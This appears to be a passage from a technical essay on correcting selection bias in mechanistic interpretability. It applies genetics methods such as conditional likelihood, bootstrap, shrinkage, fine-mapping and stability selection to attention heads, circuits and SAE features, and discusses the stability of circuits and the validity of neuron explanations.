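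Failure under new conditions doesn't refute the original claim if that claim was narrow enough. The 2007 working group made the same point about populations. Several studies had linked variants in the gene TCF7L2 to diabetes, but the association differed in West African and East Asian populations, and geneticists used the difference to narrow down where the causal variant lay. Similarly, if a head matters for some templates but not others, the difference is a clue to what the head responds to. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three studies of heads that are active when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, and found that the heads' behaviour depends on the subject, more so in larger models.

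Dahiya and Blondin tested their behavioural finding at several of these levels. The original Pythia 160M chose the right name 32% of the time at its worst point in training. With new names and templates the figure was 34%, and in nine further training runs it ranged from 15% to 36%, always below the 50% expected by chance. These runs replicate the mistake and its dependence on the repeated name, but not the role of the heads, which Dahiya and Blondin tested in only four models.

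A genetic variant has the same position in every person's genome, but a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, which makes it hard to test the head's role in a new training run. Swapping heads 1 and 6 in a layer, along with their weights, would leave the model's output unchanged. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two models, even if both have the same design and training data. Researchers can therefore confirm a claim about "head 3.1" only in the model where they found it.

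A component's role can recur across training runs even when its position varies. Trott suggests comparing components by what they do, when they form in training, where they are, how they interact with other components, and how their weights or activations are arranged. To try this out, Trott measured how strongly attention heads attend to the preceding token in nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes. Heads with this pattern formed in every run, at around 1,000 training steps. Their positions varied more than their timing. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. The comparison covers only attention, so it doesn't show that the heads serve the same function in the model.

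The same attention pattern can differ greatly in importance between models. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) ablated several types of head in three models of similar size while the models completed sentences like the one about Mary and John. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads that attend to | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
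| The preceding token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| The right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| The repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Each model depends most on a different type. Xu tried three other tasks, and no two of the 12 combinations of task and model shared a most important type with an effect of similar size. Some of the smaller effects are uncertain. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered OLMo's accuracy by about 10 points on average, so the 17-point drop for heads that attend to the right name is weak evidence that those heads matter. The 82-point drop in Pythia is not in doubt, but a researcher who studied only Pythia would have been wrong to expect the same drop in the other two models.

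Looking for a role in a new model is another round of selection. With 1,024 heads to choose from, some head will probably fit a loose description by chance. The researcher should therefore write down the criterion for the role before examining the new model, use one set of prompts to find the heads that meet it, and measure their effects on a different set.

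## Correcting the reported effect sizes

If a fixed benchmark is too small to split, or if a researcher has fresh prompts but wants to use the screening data as well, statistical corrections can reduce the inflation in the selected components' scores. Unlike a fresh measurement, these corrections require assumptions about the selection rule and sometimes about the true effects of all the other components.

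### Allowing for the cut-off

The simplest correction needs only a winner's score, its standard error and the cut-off. The likelihood of a true effect μ measures how probable the observed score would be if μ were correct. Conditional likelihood divides this by the probability of passing, because the researcher reports only heads that pass:

L(μ) = φ((x − μ)/s) / P(pass | μ),

where x is the score and s its standard error. The corrected estimate is the μ at which L is highest. If the screen keeps every score above a cut-off, this is the true effect whose average passing score equals x, so the researcher can find it by running the inflation formula backwards. In the 1,024-head example, a head that scores 0.23 nats gets a corrected effect of 0.09.

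Ghosh, Zou and Wright (2008), in *Estimating odds ratios in genome scans*, designed their version for published studies, which often report an estimate and its standard error but not the original data. They propose three estimates: the peak of L, its mean, and the average of the two. If the screen keeps large scores in either direction, as a genome scan does, these are 0.09, 0.14 and 0.12 for a head that scores 0.23. The peak is more accurate when the true effect is near zero, and the mean is more accurate when the effect is larger.

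Zhong and Prentice published a similar method for two-stage scans the same year. According to Forde and colleagues, Zhong and Prentice's best estimate was nearly unbiased except when statistical power was very low, but at low to moderate power it varied more from sample to sample than the uncorrected estimate.

Conditional likelihood is unstable just above the cut-off. Null heads that pass score 0.22 on average, so a score of 0.21 is below average even for them. In the example, which keeps only positive scores, L peaks at −0.27 nats for a score of 0.21. The correction therefore changes the estimate from a head that helps the behaviour to one that works strongly against it.

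A researcher with fresh prompts can combine the scores on them with the screening scores to get an unbiased estimate. *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios* (Bowden and Dudbridge, 2009) describes a method that starts from the ordinary combined estimate and subtracts the part due to selection. Suppose a head scores 0.25 on the screen and 0.15 on 100 fresh prompts. The plain average is 0.20, and the corrected estimate is 0.16. For a head far above the cut-off, the correction is close to zero, and the screening data count as much as the fresh data. *Accounting for selection and correlation* (Robertson, Prevost and Bowden, 2016) extends the method to correlated estimates, provided the correlations are known.

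### Repeating the selection on resampled prompts

The bootstrap estimates the inflation by repeating the selection many times. Each time, the researcher draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, which leaves out about 37. The researcher ranks the heads on the drawn prompts, then compares the top heads' scores on those prompts with their scores on the prompts left out. The average difference is the estimated inflation. This needs no new patching, because the effect of every head on every prompt is already known. The bootstrap also accounts for selection by rank, which conditional likelihood does not. If prompts share templates, the researcher should draw all the prompts from a template together.

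Sun and Bull (2005) introduced this approach for genome scans and found that it reduced the bias most when the true effect was small or zero. Forde and colleagues point out that the corrected estimates of small effects were still too high.

Forde and colleagues' own version needs only the scores and standard errors. It adds simulated noise to every score, ranks the heads again, and records how far the new top scores exceed the same heads' original scores. If none of the 1,000 heads had a real effect, subtracting this excess would lower the highest score from 0.23 to about 0.07 on average, not to zero. The correction is too small because the simulation treats the original scores as true effects, although noise has already spread them out.

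Correcting an effect size can also change how many people a replication needs. In *BR-squared*, Sun applied the bootstrap to genome-wide scans for psoriasis and for a measure of blood sugar, and many estimated effects fell by more than half. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

### Shrinking with the help of the other heads

Shrinkage uses the scores of all the heads to work out how common large true effects are. In the 1,024-head example, the true distribution is known, so the calculation is exact. Consider a head that scores 0.23. The expected number of null heads within 0.005 of that score is 0.258, and the expected number of working heads is 0.251. The probability that this head is null is therefore

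0.258 / (0.258 + 0.251) = 51%.

The head's local false discovery rate, the probability that it has no real effect given its score, is 0.51. If it does have a real effect, the expected size is 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.07²) = 0.89 times its score, or 0.20 nats. Multiplying by the probability of a real effect gives a shrunken estimate of 0.49 × 0.20 = 0.10 nats.

Here are the results for the six winners from the Benjamini-Hochberg table:

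| Score (nats) | Probability of being null | Conditional likelihood | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | below 0.1% | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 0.33 | 0.6% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 0.28 | 9% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 30% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 0.22 | 61% | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.21 | 70% | −0.27 | 0.06 |

The fifth head has a q-value of 0.17 but a 61% probability of being null. The 61% is the relevant figure for a researcher deciding whether to spend a week on that head.

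The shrunken estimate of 0.10 for a score of 0.23 averages two cases, a true effect of zero and one of around 0.20, so it is better to also report the probability that the true effect is zero. The estimate doesn't depend on the cut-off, since heads that score 0.23 have an average true effect of 0.10 whatever rule the researcher used to pick them.

With real data, the share of null heads is uncertain, and the result depends heavily on it:

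| Assumed share of null heads | Probability that a head scoring 0.23 is null | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 18% | 0.17 |
| 95% | 32% | 0.14 |
| 97.7% (true value) | 51% | 0.10 |
| 99% | 71% | 0.06 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 0.01 |

Storey's method, which counts large p-values, would estimate this share with a standard error of about three percentage points, too large to reliably distinguish 95% from 99%. The assumed spread of the working heads' effects also matters, mainly if it is too small. Halving it to 0.1 lowers the estimate from 0.10 to 0.05, while doubling it to 0.4 barely changes the estimate.

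### Estimating the distribution from the scores

Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examines a formula that gives the shrunken estimate without a separate model of the true effects:

E[μ | x] = x + s² · d/dx ln p(x),

where p(x) is the distribution of all the scores. If p falls steeply at x, more heads have arrived there from below, through lucky noise, than from above, so the estimate should come down. In the example, a bin 0.01 nats wide would hold 0.67 heads on average at a score of 0.22, and 0.40 at 0.24. The logarithm of p therefore falls at a rate of about 26 per nat. Multiplying by 0.07² gives a correction of −0.13, which again takes 0.23 down to 0.10.

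These bins hold less than one head each, so a researcher with a single set of 1,024 scores would have to estimate the slope by fitting a smooth curve. The fit is least reliable among the top scores, where the correction matters most.

Adaptive shrinkage (Stephens, 2016, *False discovery rates*) makes the fit more stable by assuming that the distribution of true effects has a single peak at zero, so that larger effects are never more common than smaller ones in the same direction. The method finds the single-peaked distribution that best fits the components' estimates and standard errors, then uses it to calculate a shrunken estimate for each component.

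Stephens also proposes the local false sign rate, the probability of being wrong about whether an effect is positive or negative, which is useful when few effects are exactly zero. Suppose the 1,000 null heads instead have tiny effects with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats. The local false discovery rate is then zero for every head, because none is null. A head that scores 0.23 has a local false sign rate of 11%. It still has a 60% chance of being one of the weak heads, and its shrunken estimate is 0.09, almost the same as before. The shrunken estimate therefore depends much less on whether weak effects are exactly zero than the false discovery rate does.

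### How the corrections performed in genetics

Palmer and Pe'er corrected reported genetic effects for each study's p-value threshold and used them to predict how many findings would replicate. For 1,652 independent findings in 100 papers, they predicted 1,498 replications from the uncorrected effects and 888 from the corrected ones. The actual number was 793, at p < 0.05. In the 39 papers that reported proper sample sizes and used populations of similar ancestry, they predicted 458 replications out of 707 from the corrected effects, and the actual number was 457.

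That is strong evidence that selection explains most of the shortfall, but the total can be correct even when individual estimates are wrong, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Forde and colleagues tested individual estimates. For each of three traits (body mass index, height and type 2 diabetes), they split data on about 333,000 people in half. They corrected the significant effects from one half and compared them with estimates from the other, then swapped the halves, which gave six tests.

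In five of the six tests, at least one of the three conditional-likelihood estimates had a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected effects. In one test on height, using the peak of the likelihood as the estimate more than tripled the error. The main cause was overcorrection near the threshold, as with the head that scored 0.21. The bootstrap reduced the error by about 40% on average for body mass index and height. Several versions of shrinkage did about as well, and no method was clearly best.

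All the methods failed on one of the diabetes tests. Its 31 significant variants were mostly strongly correlated neighbours representing only one or two separate signals, and most of their effects happened to be larger in the second half. Forde and colleagues suggest using shrinkage or the bootstrap only when there are at least 30 independent significant signals. The 1,024-head example would fall well short, with about four working heads above its cut-off. A screen of many thousands of SAE features might reach 30 if the selected features were not near-duplicates.

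### Matching the correction to the purpose

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares corrections for experiments that test several treatments and adopt the best. It separates three aims that also apply to heads. A researcher may want to estimate the true effect of the selected head, to estimate the true effect of the best head in the model, or only to select the best head. Regret is the loss from selecting a head that is worse than the best one.

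In the simulations, no correction was best for every aim. When two treatments were equally good, cross-fitting had the least bias. When they differed by 0.8 standard deviations or more, the uncorrected estimate was best for every aim, because selection caused little inflation and a correction only added noise. Picking the treatment with the highest raw average also gave the lowest regret, since splitting the data leaves less data for choosing the treatment.

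Berman and colleagues also simulated experiments like those on a commercial testing platform, with two to ten treatments, 82% of them null. Shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error with few treatments, and the bootstrap with more. In practice, this means using all the data to choose heads, then correcting the effects before reporting them. Shrinkage may do better in interpretability than in these simulations, because the distribution of true effects is much easier to estimate from 1,024 heads than from ten treatments.

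### Intervals for selected heads

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, or 0.14 nats in the example. It contains the true effect 95% of the time for a head that the researcher picked in advance. For null heads that score above 0.20, it never contains the true effect, because the whole interval lies above zero. For heads with a true effect of 0.10 that pass, it contains the true effect 67% of the time. Across all the winners in the example, only about 62% of the intervals contain the true effect.

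Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed a correction in 2005 that controls the false coverage rate, the average share of reported intervals that miss the true value. To keep this rate at or below q after selecting R of m components, the researcher gives each interval a confidence level of 1 − qR/m instead of 1 − q. With six heads selected from 1,024 and q at 5%, the level is 99.97%, and each interval extends 0.25 nats on either side of the score. The guarantee holds for independent scores and for some kinds of positive dependence. The correction leaves the interval centred on the inflated score.

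Another option is to build the interval from the conditional likelihood. The table compares the results for a head that scores 0.23.

| Type of interval | Range (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary 95% | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| False coverage rate of 5% | −0.02 to 0.48 |
| Conditional on passing the cut-off | −0.38 to 0.35 |
| Shrinkage with the true distribution | 0 to 0.31 |

Conditional intervals can be extremely long. For a score of 0.201, the lower limit would be about −18 nats. Berman and colleagues describe the same problem in experiments where the two best treatments nearly tie. One solution, the hybrid interval, cuts off the conditional interval at the limits of a wider interval that is valid for all treatments at once. The shrinkage interval is the shortest of the three corrected intervals, but only because it uses the true distribution of effects, which a real study would have to estimate.

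### Where shrinkage can go wrong

Simple forms of shrinkage can badly underestimate a few very large effects when most effects are tiny. Suppose a researcher fits a single normal distribution to the true effects of all 1,024 heads. Most effects are zero, so the fitted distribution is narrow, and every score shrinks to 16% of its value. A head that scores 0.41 gets an estimate of 0.07, although its expected true effect is 0.37. Berman and colleagues warn of this downward bias when one treatment is far better than the rest.

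Adaptive shrinkage avoids this by allowing a sharp peak at zero with long tails. It assumes there are no other peaks, which would be wrong if the working heads formed a separate cluster, say around 0.4 nats. *A practical guide to methods controlling false discoveries in computational biology* tested such cases and found only a slight rise in the false discovery rate. That is reassuring for selecting components, but it doesn't show whether the estimated effects are accurate.

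The same score can be strong or weak evidence, depending on its standard error. A score of 0.23 shrinks only to 0.22 if its standard error is 0.035, but to less than 0.01 if its standard error is 0.14. Shrinkage therefore needs a standard error for each component, and this estimate may be very inaccurate for an SAE feature that is active on only a few prompts. Many methods also assume that the standard error is unrelated to the true effect. Heads may violate this assumption, because the effect of an important head can vary widely between prompts, while an irrelevant head barely changes the output on any of them.

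Errors that all heads share can make the calculated probabilities far too optimistic. Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.2 because of shared noise, and that noise is two standard deviations above its mean. Every score is then 0.06 nats too high, and a head that scores 0.23 has an 84% chance of being null instead of the calculated 51%. The researcher could notice the shift because the median score would be about 0.06 instead of zero. *A unified approach to false discovery rate estimation* (Strimmer, 2008) describes a method that estimates the null distribution from the data. This would correct for the shift, but it would also remove a real effect that most heads share.

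Shrinkage can't remove the approximation error of a gradient score, because it treats any persistent part of a score as a true effect. Adding prompts makes this worse, because the standard error falls and the method then shrinks the scores less, leaving more of the approximation error. Genetics has a similar problem with confounding. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, found that the winner's curse often doesn't fully explain why findings fail to replicate, and they model confounding separately. For heads, the researcher can patch the selected heads directly before shrinking their scores, even with only the prompts from the screen.

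## Dealing with correlated components and unstable selections

Fresh prompts and direct patching can establish that a signal is real, and shrinkage can correct its size, but the signal may still be attributed to the wrong component. When several components carry the same information, which one scores highest depends on chance and may change with another sample of prompts.

### Why the top variant is often the wrong one

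Geneticists call the correlation between neighbouring variants linkage disequilibrium. Because of it, a variant that has no effect on a trait will be associated with the trait if it is usually inherited with a variant that does have an effect. The association is real and will replicate, so a stricter threshold or a second cohort won't remove it.

Suppose the causal variant has an expected z-score of 6, and a harmless neighbour has a correlation of r with it. The neighbour's expected z-score is 6r, and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)). If r is 0.95, the neighbour scores higher about 17% of the time. If r is 0.99, this rises to 34%, and with several such neighbours, one of them will usually have the highest score. Quadrupling the sample size would double the expected z-scores and reduce these figures to 3% and 20%. If two variants always occur together,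 no sample is large enough to separate them.

### Fine-mapping and credible sets

In fine-mapping, geneticists give each variant in a region a probability of being the causal one. The simplest version assumes that exactly one variant affects the trait, and that all are equally likely before seeing the data. If geneticists also assume little about the size of the effect, each variant's probability is roughly proportional to exp(z²/2).

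| Variant | z-score | Probability of being causal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 76% |
| B | 5.8 | 23% |
| C | 5.2 | 1% |
| D | 3.0 | about one in a million |

The 95% credible set is the smallest group of variants whose probabilities add up to at least 95%, here A and B. D has a p-value of 0.003 when tested alone, but its correlation with the causal variant is enough to explain that.

A region can also contain several causal variants. *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Gao Wang, Sarkar, Carbonetto and Stephens, 2020) introduced SuSiE, short for "sum of single effects", which treats the trait as a sum of effects, each due to exactly one variant. To estimate one effect, SuSiE subtracts its current estimates of all the others from the trait and repeats the one-variant calculation on what is left. It cycles through the effects until the estimates settle, then gives each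 effect its own credible set. It discards any set whose members are only weakly correlated, because such a set usually means there was no further effect to find.

Suppose variants 1 and 2 always occur together, as do variants 3 and 4, and the causal variants are 1 and 4. A method that picks single variants has to choose arbitrarily within each pair, and might report 2 and 3. Giving each of the four a probability of 50% reflects this uncertainty, but doesn't show which variants are alternatives to each other. SuSiE reports two sets, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, each containing one causal variant.

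### Where the parallel with SAE features ends

SAE features that are active on the same texts cause the same problem when a researcher asks which of them track a label from outside the model, such as whether a film review is positive. The researcher can apply SuSiE by treating features as variants and reviews as people. SuSiE assumes a linear relationship and normally distributed noise, so its probabilities would be approximate.

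To find out which components affect the model's own output, the researcher can intervene instead. If two features in the same layer are always active together but only one affects the output, patching each one separately will show which one does.

But separate patching can still mislead when two features have similar directions. Suppose later layers respond only to feature B's direction, and feature A's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it. Removing one unit of A removes 0.9 units along B's direction, so A appears to have most of B's effect. A researcher should therefore check whether the selected features have similar directions, as well as whether they are active together.

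### Backup heads

Ablating heads one at a time understates the importance of redundant heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings that backup heads can compensate for an important ablated attention head by contributing more.

Suppose heads A and B can each do the same job:

| Heads ablated | Drop in log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|
| A | 0.05 |
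| B | 0.05 |
| A and B | 0.60 |

In the 1,024-head example, each of these heads would pass the 0.20 cut-off less than 2% of the time. Using more prompts would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.05. Patching every pair of heads would find them, but there are 523,776 pairs.

A researcher who already suspects A can use far less compute by ablating A and then repeating the screen. B's score then rises from 0.05 to 0.55, which suggests that B is a backup for A. Geneticists also repeat a scan while holding the top variant constant. In their case, a score that falls towards zero suggests a passenger, a variant that scored well only because it is correlated with the top one.

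Patching in the opposite direction can find both heads even if the researcher doesn't already suspect either one. The researcher runs the model on the second prompt, which has a different right answer, and restores one head's activation from the first prompt. If A and B work in parallel, restoring either one recovers most of the effect. This method misses a backup head that becomes active only when another head fails, because the backup's activation on the first prompt contains little to restore.

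A researcher can test every combination of edges in a small circuit. A circuit of 13 edges has 78 pairs and 8,192 subsets, but one of 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets (Senthil Kumar, 2026, *Circuit Condensation*). Senthil Kumar therefore trains a small add-on to the model that concentrates a behaviour into fewer edges. Exhaustive tests of 19 such circuits found that 11 had no smaller subset that was good enough, and pair ablations revealed dependencies that single ablations had missed. However, these results describe the retrained model, and the original may distribute the behaviour across its edges differently.

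### How much circuits change between samples

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two selections as the number of components in both, divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two top-ten lists that share eight heads have an index of 8/12, or 0.67. To reach 0.8, they must share nine.

Méloux and colleagues used this index to test how stable circuits are. With exact interventions, the standard deviation they had measured was about half an edge's mean effect, which gives a relative error of about 5% in an average over 100 prompts. With attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the relative error is often over 10%. Errors of that size rarely push a strong edge out of a circuit, but they can reorder many edges with similar scores.

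To see how this affects whole circuits, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of prompts and searched for a circuit on each. They scored edges with EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. The mean Jaccard index was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. It ranged from 0.33 for a Llama model continuing a date to 1.00 for GPT-2 small choosing between singular and plural verbs.

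They tentatively propose that a circuit should count as stable if its mean index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of their eight combinations of model and task meets this standard. The standard is harder for small circuits to meet, since replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the index to 0.75.

Circuits from newly generated datasets and from paraphrased prompts agreed better, with mean indices of 0.790 and 0.799. The paraphrasing test did not include the task with singular and plural verbs. On the five combinations common to all three tests, the mean index is 0.43 for bootstrap samples, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

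Part of this gap may come from the bootstrap itself. Scores from a bootstrap sample of 100 prompts contain both the original sample's chance error and the error from resampling, so they are as noisy as scores from a fresh sample of 50 prompts. In the 1,024-head example, about 22 null heads would score above 0.20 in each bootstrap sample, compared with two in a fresh sample of 100. The lists of winners from two bootstrap samples would have an overlap of about 0.16, compared with 0.31 for two fresh samples of 100.

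The bootstrap can also overestimate overlap. If every head were null, two lists from fresh prompts would almost never share a head, but two bootstrap lists would have an overlap of about 0.1, because both reuse the prompts on which certain heads happened to score high.

Resampling probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In Llama-3.2-1B, circuits found on bootstrap samples for the task with Mary and John gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits found on new datasets. Repeated prompts alone are unlikely to make circuits that much worse, so the two tests may have differed in other ways. Failing to reproduce the model's answer on two thirds of prompts is also a more basic problem than instability.

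### Unstable scores and different templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute part of the instability to the way EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. They instead multiply the gradient at each step by the activation's change during that step, then add up the results.

Suppose an activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3 over three steps, and the output responds only during the first and last steps, with a gradient of 1. The true effect is 0.67. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient, 0.67, by the total change, 1.67, and gives 1.11. It would rank this component above one with a constant gradient and a true effect of 1.00. Multiplying the gradient by the change at each step and summing the results gives the correct 0.67.

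Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn without replacement from a pool of about 10,000. Circuits from the step-by-step method overlapped across samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, but they did not consistently reproduce the model's behaviour better. The proof supporting the step-by-step method concerns the ranking of components whose effects add up, so the evidence linking the method to stability comes only from the experiments.

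Other variation reflects real differences between prompts. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in which GPT-2 small had to choose a singular or plural verb. The prompts fell into two groups of templates, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, patching with a circuit found on one prompt made the model favour the wrong verb form on another. Wu and colleagues conclude that a circuit covering every way of phrasing a task may be unattainable.

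The high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases is compatible with this result, since they averaged scores over whole datasets and didn't paraphrase the verb task. An average over a fixed mixture of templates can be very stable even if it describes no single template well. A researcher should therefore calculate stability within each template before combining templates.

### Different circuits that do the same job

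Bayat Makou and colleagues found low overlap between circuits even with fresh data and a single type of prompt. They tested five Pythia models on continuing a repeated sequence of random words. They varied how common the words were across five conditions and extracted three circuits per condition from newly generated sequences. Their method removes an edge whenever patching it barely changes the output.

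In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from the same condition had a mean Jaccard index of only 0.385. Yet in every model, circuits were almost equally accurate on the sequences used to find them and on those used to find another circuit in the same condition, with a ratio between 0.99 and 1.02.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If two edges can perform the same function, the search can remove either one, and removing one makes the other necessary. Small differences in the data then determine which edge stays.

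Three results support this explanation:

- In Pythia 1.4B, the edges that appeared in all five conditions had only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. In all but the smallest model, using the edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap.
- Adding the edges found in only one condition to those found in all five raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, compared with 1 to 3 for the same number of random edges.
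- The edges found in only one condition added almost nothing once the circuit included those found in at least three.

Edges that are useful alone but unnecessary when others are present act as substitutes. An edge may therefore be selected rarely without being a false winner, and keeping only the edges that appear on every list can break a working circuit.

The researchers also checked that their method can detect circuits that really differ. They trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. Circuits for the same rule had a mean index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Adding edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

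### Stability depends on the size of the component

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks with circuits made of single neurons. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the study took the top 10% of components by EAP-IG score as its circuit, then measured what share of them also appeared in at least half of the task's other single-prompt circuits. The median share was 88.6% for heads and blocks, but 3.9% for neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, SAE features were only slightly more consistent than neurons.

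The stable circuits, made of heads and blocks, were not specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. In a Llama model, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general work that every task needs, while neurons are too fine a unit to recur across prompts.

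A high overlap can therefore mean that the method keeps finding the same general-purpose parts. Overlap can also depend on the scoring method. For heads and blocks, the circuits that two scoring methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 between circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks.

### Reporting selection frequencies

A study should also report how often it selected each component, because an average overlap doesn't show which ones are unstable. Méloux and colleagues did this for 330 circuits of GPT-2 small on the date task, varying the data and the method's settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges (1.4%) appeared in any circuit, and the method rarely selected the same subset of them. Of those 464 edges, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. Four appear in more than 80% according to their list, although they give the number as seven in the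 text.

In the 1,024-head example, a researcher could repeatedly draw 50 of the 100 prompts without replacement and keep the top six heads each time. The table shows approximately how often each of the six earlier winners is kept, next to the probability from the shrinkage calculation that it has a real effect.

| Score (nats) | Selection frequency | Probability of a real effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 98% | over 99.9% |
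| 0.33 | 80% | 99% |
| 0.28 | 56% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 39% | 70% |
| 0.22 | 24% | 39% |
| 0.21 | 20% | 30% |

The third head appears in only 56% of the lists but has a 91% chance of being real. Its score is close to the cutoff for the top six, so small changes move it in and out of the lists. Selection frequency measures how repeatable the choice is, not the probability that the component matters.

Selection frequencies can still limit false discoveries. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2010), in *Stability selection*, proved that if a method selects q of m components from each half-sample, the expected number of null components with a frequency of at least π is no more than q²/((2π − 1)m). The bound holds if π is above one half, all null components are equally likely to be selected, and the method does no worse than random guessing. With q = 6, m = 1,024 and π = 75%, the expected number of null heads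 is at most 0.07, and the researcher keeps the top two heads. As with the bootstrap, prompts that share a template should stay together.

### Naming interchangeable components

A frequency cut-off can remove both members of a redundant pair. Suppose a circuit search selects edge P in 52 of 100 samples and edge Q in 46, but selects both together only once. Neither edge meets a 75% cut-off, although at least one of them appears in 97 of the 100 circuits. A researcher should look for pairs where the search nearly always selects one component but rarely both, then patch each component separately and both together.

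| Result of patching | What to report |
|---|---|
| P has a large effect and Q has almost none | P |
| Each has a small effect, but together they have a large one | P and Q as a group that can do the same job |
| Each has a large effect | P and Q separately |
| All the effects are small | No established effect |

The researcher should measure the chosen pair on fresh prompts and compare it with random pairs matched by layer. The same applies to larger groups, such as SAE features with similar directions. The matched comparison is even more important for these groups, because removing many components can damage almost any behaviour.

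If no intervention can separate the candidates, as when the claim is only that some feature tracks a label, the researcher can report a credible set. A credible set for one effect contains a single true source that the data can't yet identify, and more varied texts may narrow it down. This differs from a redundant group, which no amount of data will reduce to one member because each member can produce the effect alone.

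## Explaining the winners without selecting again

Testing a head on fresh prompts can confirm that it affects the model's output without confirming that the researcher has correctly described what it does. Huang's five GPT-2 heads, for example, passed a held-out test but failed a test of whether they were specific to copying. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats describing a component and validating the description as separate steps. During these steps, the researcher chooses which texts to read, which explanation to report and which prompts to test it on, and any of these choices can reintroduce selection bias.

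### Reading only the strongest examples

Researchers usually explain a neuron or SAE feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this can mislead in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They collected the ten sentences from each of four datasets that most activated a neuron in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear explanation and had no reason to doubt it.

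For each set of ten sentences, two of six annotators then looked for patterns. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether these were top sentences or random ones.

| Ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

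Random directions did as well as neurons, so finding a pattern was no evidence that a neuron had a special meaning. Judging by the table, a single annotator would have found a pattern in about a third of the random sets. Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the top sentences come from a different region for each dataset. Sentences that are close together in that space tend to be alike, so the top ten have something in common whatever the direction. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there. Some neurons did have a consistent relationship with particular words in all four datasets, so the illusion doesn't mean that every pattern is false.

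### Testing explanations on ordinary text

An explanation should predict when a component is inactive or weakly active, as well as when it is most active. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that a test on top examples measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the explanation. Suppose a neuron responds only to the dogs and the cat in a set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanations "pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall. The Jaccard index, which also penalises an explanation for fitting pictures that don't activate the neuron, is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal". Of the 18 measures that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, only five, including correlation across all inputs, reliably penalised explanations that were too broad or too narrow.

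Another check is to write new text that fits the explanation. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose published explanation was web development instructions. Text written to fit that explanation didn't activate the feature at all, while text about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. The case was chosen to illustrate the paper's own method, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

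Automated scores can be high for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In a test called fuzzing, a language model reads an explanation and judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit it. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features. Texts that didn't activate the feature had 3.6 marked tokens on average, compared with 1.9 for texts that did. A rule given the number of marked tokens in the inactive texts, but not the explanation, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of text. The language models were right 83.8% of the time.

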